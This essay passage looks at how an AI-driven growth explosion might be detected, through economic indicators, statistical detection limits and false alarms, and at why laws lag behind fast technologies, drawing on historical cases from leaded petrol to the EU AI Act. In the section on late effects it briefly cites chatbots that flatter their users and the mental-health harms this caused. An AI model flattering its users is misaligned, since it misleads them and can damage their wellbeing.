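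Nordhaus looked for earlier signs, using a model in which the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. As computers get cheaper, their share of firms' costs rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose the workforce is fixed and the stock of capital grows as fast as output. In the model, growth then depends on how much of all income goes to the owners of capital:

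growth rate = yearly improvement in capital × capital's share ÷ (1 − capital's share)

If capital becomes 10% more productive every year, output grows by 5% a year when capital earns a third of income, 10% when it earns half and 20% when it earns two-thirds. Nordhaus simulated an economy like this with an elasticity of 1.25. The capital stock lagged behind output, so growth passed 20% only when capital's share reached about 80%. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

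*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a model in which the rate of innovation never changes, but growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves quickly keeps getting bigger. Steady technical progress therefore doesn't rule out a later acceleration, and capital's share of income might give decades of warning.

The table shows what Nordhaus found when he tested the model's predictions on American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

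| Expected sign of a singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
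| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of all capital | The share has risen, though computer equipment's part of it fell recently | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computers raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus projected the two positive trends and concluded that the singularity was not near. On his projections, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become as dominant.

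The projected dates are less convincing than the tests, because a straight-line projection assumes that the trend won't accelerate. Nordhaus also noted that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or faulty measurement. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the method relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data, but still thought recent stagnation was a reason to expect more, since periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist. Allowing for this would delay the dates from Roodman's model by at least 20 to 40 years.

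### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped that economists would track the evidence over time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now does this for the United States, using twelve indicators updated monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the others, two of them because the data are poor. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it wasn't sure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab thinks it would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

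Nordhaus and the lab also disagree about interest rates. Nordhaus predicts in his manuscript that real interest rates would fall to zero. The lab expects them to rise, because people who think they will soon be much richer have little reason to save. Interest rates aren't much use as a warning if economists disagree about which way they would move.

To judge an indicator, the lab first fits a straight trend to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the values strayed from that trend and for how long. It then simulates what might have happened after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010 and only the random variation had continued, and compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values. The lab counts a result at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one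 at or below the 20th as evidence against one, and anything else as neutral.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in output per hour; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |

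The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted two strong, three mild and seven neutral indicators in May, according to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The later count differs because of real interest rates, which an earlier version of the tracker rated as neutral.

Some indicators would score well by chance. Even if every trend had gone flat in 2010, about 0.6 of the twelve indicators should show strong evidence at any time, and about 1.8 should show mild evidence. So two or three should be above the 80th percentile, but six are. If the indicators were independent, the chance of that many would be only about 2%. They aren't independent, because several measure overlapping kinds of investment.

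The bigger problem is the comparison with a flat trend. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 and typically strays from its trend by 2 points. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level. The cut-off for strong evidence would be about 3.3 points, so the share would easily exceed it without having accelerated.

Both strong indicators fit this description, since the lab says they continue historical upward trends. Nordhaus found that capital's share was already rising in the 1990s, long before modern AI. The lab counts persistent trends because an economy run by machines would need capital's share to keep rising towards 100%. But that share has also risen through decades of ordinary growth. Computing equipment, one of the mild indicators, is even weaker evidence, because its share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to the level of the early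 2000s.

The neutral readings are more informative, especially the one for electronics. The lab traces spending on electronics through the whole supply chain to measure the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour at any stage. The share is flat or falling slightly, so on this measure at least, the physical part of the loop depends on people as much as it used to.

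### How many improvements it takes

The tracker relies on noisy data about a whole economy. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked how early an observer could detect acceleration under nearly ideal conditions. In their model, progress comes in separate steps that arrive after random waits, and each step raises capability by the same percentage. The steps arrive at a constant average rate if growth is steady, but if it is accelerating, each step slightly raises the rate at which later ones arrive.

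Suppose B is 0.39, an illustrative value for AI software, and each step is a 1% improvement. Each step then raises the arrival rate by about 0.39%. An observer can learn almost nothing about this from one wait, because random waits of this kind typically vary by as much as their average. After 100 steps, however, the average wait has fallen by about a third, and an observer who has recorded every step can start to detect the fall.

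For small steps, the number an observer needs is roughly:

steps needed ≈ 3.19 ÷ (B × step size)^(2/3)

This allows a 5% risk of mistaking steady growth for acceleration and a 5% risk of the opposite mistake. With B at 0.39 and a step size of 0.01, the formula gives 129 steps, and the exact answer is 130. By then, capability is about 3.6 times its starting level and improvements are arriving about 66% faster.

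Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. The evidence grows with the cube of the number of steps, because later steps add to the record and come from a time when accelerating and steady growth differ more. If acceleration is an eighth as strong, an observer needs four times as many steps to detect it.

The size of the steps makes a big difference.

| Size of each improvement | Steps needed | Rise in capability by then | Expected time left, as a share of the original total |
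|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 33% |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 9% |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 1% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, an observer could detect the explosion with more than half of the time still to go. If it consists of a few great breakthroughs, the observer would have too few pieces of evidence to detect the explosion until it was nearly over.

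These figures are optimistic because they assume the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement, and knows that any acceleration began with the first one. An observer who didn't know the starting rate might need about 1.6 times as many steps, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. With 1% steps, that would be about 206 steps, over which capability would rise nearly eightfold. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of steps is always enough, because the true acceleration might be too weak to detect in that many steps.

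The observer in the model also makes only one decision. Real observers check again whenever new figures come out, which gives them more chances of a false alarm. If each check had a 5% risk of a false alarm, twenty independent checks would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Checks of a growing record reuse earlier data, so they aren't independent and the true risk is lower, but it still rises with each check.

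Even a correct alarm wouldn't give a precise date for the explosion. In the version of the model where each step doubles capability, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from 2.1 to 7.1 times. This relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the explosion approaches. If a safeguard took a year to put in place, people would have to start while a doubling still took at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. In Li and colleagues' main illustration, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so even a safeguard begun on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of being ready. They stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development.

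### How many years of output it takes

World output is harder to test, because growth figures arrive slowly and recessions disturb them. Suppose growth starts at 3% and typically strays from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, independently each year. An observer fits a straight line to the growth rates and concludes that growth is accelerating if the slope is too steep to be likely by chance. The slope's standard error after n years is:

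standard error = 1.5 ÷ √((n³ − n) ÷ 12)

After 31 years, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.03 points a year. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the observer can report acceleration only if the estimated slope is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 0.05 points a year. So if the growth rate really rises by 0.05 points a year, the observer has an even chance of detecting it by then.

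| True rise in growth each year | Years for an even chance of detection | Growth rate by then | Years for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 31 | about 4.5% | 49 |
| 0.2 points | 12 | about 5.4% | 19 |

As in the model with separate steps, the cube in the formula means that acceleration four times as strong takes about two-fifths as long to detect.

Roodman's long-run estimate of B, 0.55, implies that the growth rate of an economy growing by 3% a year would rise by about 0.05 percentage points a year. On his curve that yearly rise also grows, which shortens the wait for an even chance of detecting the acceleration from 31 years to about 23. Output on the same curve would reach infinity after about 61 years, so more than a third of that time would pass before the observer had an even chance of noticing. Output would by then have more than doubled.

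Acceleration is harder to detect in real growth rates, because bad years tend to come together. If the correlation between one year's departure from trend and the next is 0.5, detection takes about 44 years instead of 31. A decade of ordinary growth figures can therefore rule out an extreme acceleration but not a gentle one.

### Four false alarms

A statistical test can show that growth has risen but not why, and at least four ordinary events can raise it without strengthening the feedback loop.

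Recovery from a slump is the easiest to recognise. If an economy that normally grows by 2% a year shrinks by 5% instead, it has to grow by 9.5% the following year to get back to its old path. America's fast growth in 2021 was such a rebound, as FAI noted. An observer can check for a rebound by extending the trend from before the slump and seeing whether output has risen above it. Measuring growth from one peak of the business cycle to the next also avoids the problem.

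Catch-up growth can raise the world's growth rate for decades. Suppose rich countries grow by 2% a year and poorer ones by 6%, because they can copy techniques that already exist. If the poorer countries produce a fifth of world output, the world grows by 2.8%. After about 36 years they produce half of it, and the world grows by 4%, although no country has sped up. An observer can rule this out by looking separately at the leading countries, which have nobody to copy. Recalculating world growth with each country's share of output held constant also helps.

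A new technology often follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off as everyone who wants it gets it. Suppose an old economy of 100 units grows by 2% a year, and a new industry starts at half a unit and will level off at 20. Growth in the whole economy rises from 2.1% to 3.0% over the first twelve years, which looks like acceleration, but falls to 1.9% by year 25. The new industry's own growth rate gives an earlier clue, because it falls from about 29% a year at the start to about 15% by year twelve, when total growth is still near its peak. To claim lasting acceleration, an observer needs evidence that further technologies are arriving quickly enough to replace those that are levelling off.

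Investment booms are harder to judge, because a real explosion would probably include one. New factories and data centres count towards output when companies build them, even if they never prove useful. Suppose investment rises from 20% to 22% of an economy's original output over two years without displacing other spending. That adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years, then nothing once investment stops rising. If the new equipment strengthens the loop, productivity should rise too, and growth should stay high after the building slows. An observer may have to wait several years to find out, which is a problem if the explosion is fast.

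### How to judge a new claim

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who hears that progress is accelerating:

1. Choose the measure, its unit and the period before looking at the results.
2. Convert the figures to growth rates. Capital's share of income, for example, has been rising for decades, but what matters here is whether it has started to rise faster.
3. Check whether the record is long enough. With ten years of output figures and the variation assumed above, growth would have to rise by about 0.27 percentage points every year for an even chance of detection. That would add up to 2.7 points over the decade, so a smaller rise might easily be missed.
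4. Rule out a recovery, catch-up growth, a single S-curve and an investment boom.
5. Ask whether the growth rate has risen repeatedly, since one rise could be a single jump of the kind Hanson describes.
6. Look for the feedback itself, by checking whether progress still speeds up when the number of researchers and computers stays the same.
7. Ask the person making the claim to forecast the next few years and to say which results would prove them wrong. Then compare that forecast with one that assumes steady growth, made on the same day from the same data.

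## Why can a technology outrun institutions even without an explosion?

A technology can outrun the institutions that govern it while growing at a perfectly steady rate. How far ahead it gets depends on how many times it doubles during the response time, from the first credible warning to a working rule:

growth before the rule arrives = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The table shows this growth for a response time of eight years, and for an institution that works twice as fast.

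| Doubling time | Growth in 8 years | Growth in 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.3-fold | 1.15-fold |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 3.6 months | about 100 million-fold | about 10,000-fold |

With a doubling time of 20 years, officials enforce the rule on much the same technology that legislators first discussed. In the last row, which uses METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double, even the faster institution falls far behind. To act before the technology has grown more than fourfold, an institution has two doubling times, which is 40 years in the first row, four years in the second and about seven months in the third.

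The hundred million-fold figure illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast. If time horizons grew that much from 27 hours, AI could do tasks that would take one person over a million years of full-time work. Long before then, the trend will surely break or the measure will become meaningless. But two more years at the same pace would bring a hundredfold rise.

A hundredfold rise in capability needn't mean a hundredfold rise in harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of automated tools that search software for security flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who have better access to their own systems, and the tools ended up improving security. Harm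 can also rise faster than capability. A program that can almost break into a hospital's computers does no damage, while a slightly better one might shut the hospital down. The formula therefore measures how out of date a rule will be, which is only part of what determines the damage.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as machines, houses and raw materials, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions that people use to live with those things. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first, and the old customs fit it badly until people change them too. The lag is the time between the two changes.

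One of Ogburn's examples was American forests. Clearing trees made sense when settlers were few and needed farmland. Ogburn thought the country should have started conserving its forests on a large scale by about 1875, after railways and industry had begun to spread, but he found no extensive movement to do so before about 1904. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more, and it happened without an explosion in logging technology.

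A lag only requires one part of society to change before another, so it doesn't depend on exponential growth. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn did think that inventions accumulate exponentially, because a larger stock of them offers more possible combinations. But something other than technology can also change first. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives his example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove changes in the rest of the culture.

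Lags are hard to measure, as Ogburn admitted. People disagree about when an old rule stopped fitting, and a proposed reform may be worse than the rule it would replace. Response time is similarly hard to measure because someone has to decide which warning was the first credible one.

A late rule may still work. American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers long after factories had filled with dangerous machines. In one group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate then fell by about half in five years, though Ogburn didn't attribute the whole drop to the laws.

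Legal scholars call the modern version the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert collected essays on it by lawyers, engineers and philosophers in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, outdated rules govern some problems, and others have no meaningful oversight.

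Much of Marchant's evidence for acceleration shows growth at a steady rate. For example, he reports that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years for 250 years. This hardly damages his argument, which depends more on his evidence that the law is getting slower. American agencies have to do more and more analysis before they can issue a rule that will survive in court, though researchers dispute how much this has slowed them down. Marchant also accepts that delay can be useful, because a rule written too early may lock in an inferior technology, and people can plan more easily when the law is stable.

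### Why rules arrive late

The best-known explanation is a dilemma that David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the second half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

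Restricting a technology does more harm once people have built other things around it. A town can easily restrict cars while most people live near their work. Once they have bought houses 20 miles away, many of them would lose their jobs under the same restriction. Amba Kak makes this argument about software in the AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*. She thinks social media showed that regulators can hardly ever catch up once harmful business models are entrenched.

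*Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it and suggested ways to keep technologies controllable. Genus and Stirling explain that one of these was to prefer many small units to a few very large and expensive ones. A country with a hundred small power stations of several kinds can close a type that turns out to be dangerous, whereas one that depends on three huge stations of the same type may have to keep them running.

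Laws are also based on the technology that existed when they were written, and the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues compares such rules to a snapshot of a technology that has since changed. Suppose a law covers every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match the smallest model the law originally covered with about 1/81 of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply to the new model.

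Even recent laws have this problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the European Union's AI Act with a strong focus on its purpose. Broader laws stay applicable for longer, since a duty to take reasonable care can apply to a cart, a car or a computer program, but they leave developers less certain about what they have to do.

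Legislatures often act only after a disaster has made an issue a top priority. Waiting can be reasonable, because a restriction based on harm that nobody has yet seen may prove pointless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it. Waiting works fairly well when harm is small, frequent and quick to appear, as with faulty brakes, but badly when harm appears late. Suppose a product makes people ill 20 years after they start using it, and the number of users doubles every four years. By the time the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people are using the product, and even an immediate ban can't undo their exposure.

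Even when the facts are clear, people still have to agree on what to do. Suppose a proposal has to get through ten independent stages, including committees, votes and court challenges, with an 80% chance at each. Its chance of getting through all ten is about 11%. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of accumulating veto points for the American government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. Ogburn noticed that the people who need a change often aren't the people who must approve it or pay for it. Faster research can help officials draft a better proposal, but it doesn't make the people who would lose from that proposal more willing to accept it.

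A rule also has to reach everyone who can use the technology. Inspectors can visit a factory, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and a copy in another country may be beyond the law. When the American government restricted the spread of encryption software, protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption program. A company that finds a fault in its AI model can switch the model off if it runs only on the company's own computers, but it can't get back copies that people have downloaded.

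Finally, developers usually have most of the experts and money. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that people closely involved in developing a technology may be the only ones who know its likely effects early on. So the information Collingridge thought was missing may exist, but where regulators can't get it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that universities supplied much of the know-how behind today's AI but often can't afford to train such systems themselves. Regulators checking a company's claims may therefore need data that only the company has, and experts whom the company can pay far more than regulators can.

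### Which technologies are hardest to control

Institutions are most likely to fall behind when a technology has a short doubling time, costs little to obtain and has effects that appear late. Falling behind is much more serious if the harm is also irreversible, because catching up later cannot repair it.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which differ from it on most of these points. The table compares nuclear weapons with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

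| Property | Nuclear weapons | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow enough that governments didn't have to rebuild the controls every few years | Fast, since they follow the leading models by a few months |
| Cost of access | Very high, because enriched uranium is hard to produce | Low, although the largest models need expensive computers |
| Irreversible harm | Yes, on an enormous scale | Depends on the use, but nobody can recall a published model |
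| Late effects | The blast is immediate, but some illness from radiation appears years later | Some effects emerge only after millions of people have used the models |

Nuclear weapons can do far more damage at once, but governments have found their spread easier to control because they can watch for the material needed to build the weapons. Even so, control has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

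Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips come closest, and the United States restricts their export. But people can run a published model on chips they already own. If open models are only months behind the best ones, keeping the best ones secret delays others by only months. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore put most of the effort into making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to attack.

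The late effects of AI are harder to assess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and the mental health effects of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. Other harms that many people had thought imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised when they wrote. Even a regulator who had acted early on the most popular predictions might have prepared for the wrong problem.

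### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 taking place in ten years, to show how badly institutions might cope with much faster progress. On this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

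Suppose the Cuban missile crisis had lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy had had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later said he believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that decision-making would not keep up, because people can't think, talk or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions follow rigid schedules. They illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day and so has a tenth of the time to understand the same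 developments.

The second version is more convincing. The first speeds up wars and the writing of constitutions along with inventions, although the argument is that wars and politics don't speed up as easily as research. Armies would still need time to train soldiers and move them across a continent, so the Second World War would almost certainly last longer than seven months. Research wouldn't speed up evenly either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

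The time institutions take to respond leads to a similar conclusion, without assuming that political events are compressed. Suppose technology advanced ten times as fast from 1925, but a new rule still took eight years. A legislature that started work on a rule in 1925 would finish in 1933, when people would be using technology from about 2005. This requires progress to jump once to a faster pace, but not to keep accelerating.

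### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a new technology takes time to come into use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* draws on the slow and uncertain spread of earlier technologies. In a passage that *Lab vs. Life* quotes, they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses the model, and the spread of that tool through law firms. Each stage takes time. People have to learn what the tool is good for, and firms may have to reorganise their work or wait for the rules to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to intervene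 after invention.

Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. But medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and called this speed unprecedented.

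Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate the change, because they count anyone who uses AI at all. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they show why counting users isn't enough to measure the change.

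If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the doubling time of AI's capabilities is often the wrong number to put in the formula. Suppose harm depends on how much people use AI, and use doubles every two years. An eight-year response time then allows 16-fold growth instead of a hundred million-fold. That is still a lot, but a legislature has a reasonable chance of writing a rule that makes sense when it takes effect.

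The argument from slow diffusion is weakest for deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a technology. A hospital may need years to approve and install a new security system, while a criminal can try a new model on the day of its release. Slow adoption can then make things worse by delaying the defence more than the attack. They therefore base their case about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders rather than on slow diffusion.

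AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an argument that advanced systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve problems that delay their use. Earlier technologies couldn't do this. An electric motor, for example, can't redesign the factory around it. The review also notes that approval procedures, liability and public opposition could still cause delays however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that many limits lie outside the technology, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

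Slow adoption also delays the evidence of harm. Suppose a technology takes ten years to spread, and its worst effects appear only afterwards. A legislature that acts on the first credible warning has ten extra years to write a rule, but one that waits for people to get hurt starts ten years later and so gains no time.

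## How long have institutions taken to respond, and can they get faster?

Governments have taken from eleven months to half a century to respond to serious dangers. The table gives the response times in seven cases.

| Case | First credible warning | Rule or safeguard | Years | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973, federal limits on lead | 51 | 1996, ban in road vehicles |
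| Quantum attacks on encryption | 1994 | 2024, first US standards | 30 | Switch still under way |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty signed | 23 | 1970, treaty in force |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol signed | 13 | 1996, rich countries end production |
| AI, European Union | 2021 | 2025, first prohibitions apply | 4 | 2028, last rules due |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1973 | 1976, federal guidelines | 3 | Relaxed within a few years |
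| Covid-19 | January 2020 | December 2020, first mass vaccinations | 0.9 | 2021, billions of doses |

The start and end dates are both matters of judgement. People warned about AI long before the European Commission proposed its law in 2021, so four years understates the delay. For CFCs, the gases once common in fridges and spray cans, the response took only four years if one counts America's 1978 ban on most CFC sprays instead of the treaty.

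### Leaded petrol and CFCs

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922, before the product went on sale, a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust might build up along busy roads. Two years later, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the additive, and New York City banned leaded petrol.

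The manufacturers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General gave a committee about seven months to investigate. The committee examined some 250 drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of lead poisoning, and reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that illness might take longer to appear and asked for further studies. The government left those studies to the industry, which funded most of the research on leaded petrol for the next forty years.

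In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. But the push for unleaded petrol came partly because carmakers planned to meet new limits on other exhaust gases with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on lead in leaded petrol and ordered petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel. Manufacturers challenged the limits in court and lost in 1976. Over the next four years, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%.

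Governments responded much faster to CFCs, although the early evidence was weaker. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this loss. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

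A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. Diplomats also made the treaty easy to change. Its members have to review the limits at least every four years, and a large majority can tighten them for everyone without a new round of ratification. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. By 1992, five years later, the members had agreed that these countries would end almost all production by 1996.

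The rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, came faster still. Researchers warned of the risks in 1973, called in 1974 for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. NIH could enforce them without a new law because it paid for much of the research, but it could not enforce them on private companies in this way. The most advanced AI also comes from a few laboratories, but they belong to companies that fund their own work and earn billions from it.

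### Europe's AI law

The EU's AI Act shows that a binding law can take years to start working. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The law came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025.

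Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. Companies wanted technical standards explaining how to comply, but the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

The Commission therefore proposed a postponement in November 2025. The postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert. Most high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the law. At METR's current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about 20-fold in the 16 months between the old deadline and December 2027.

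Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has given itself extra months without fixing the real problem, which in her view is that the law demands too much of high-risk systems.

The same amendment also quickly introduced a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban, which took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. Banning one plainly harmful use is much easier than defining good practice for every company that uses AI in hiring.

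### How typical are these cases?

Famous cases aren't a fair sample of how institutions respond. People remember leaded petrol because the response was so slow, and the ozone treaty because it worked. Few people write histories of warnings that turned out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013) mostly collect cases in which governments acted too late. One chapter looks for the opposite mistake. It examines 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation and judges that only four were false alarms.

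A report from the US Government Accountability Office (2012) is less selective. It covers 58 significant standards that the US workplace safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. This understates response time, because the count starts when the agency began work, which may be long after the first warning, and leaves out standards that the agency never finished. The four years for Europe's first AI prohibitions look fairly quick by comparison, though the US figures come from a single agency known for its slow procedures.

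### Responses that came quickly or early

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Regulators still required large trials (Pfizer's had more than 40,000 participants), but they saved time by reviewing results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Governments also paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that some of the money might be wasted.

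Still, the eleven months depended on decades of earlier work, and a government can't run steps in parallel without such groundwork. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and had been developing the method behind the vaccine for even longer.

Cryptographers started much earlier relative to the danger. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that now protects most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacement designs in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. The response took 30 years, longer than for nuclear weapons, but nobody had yet built such a quantum computer.

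A different danger arrived first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had planned to switch their own systems to those standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

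Because the standards already existed, officials could tell people what to do without revealing the weaknesses. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their switch to the standards, and eight technology companies backed the official guidance the same day. If NIST had waited for a working attack before asking for designs, and then taken the same eight years, its standards would have arrived in 2034.

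A published encryption standard protects data only once people adopt it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to the new standard now, however quickly, will not protect data they have already copied.

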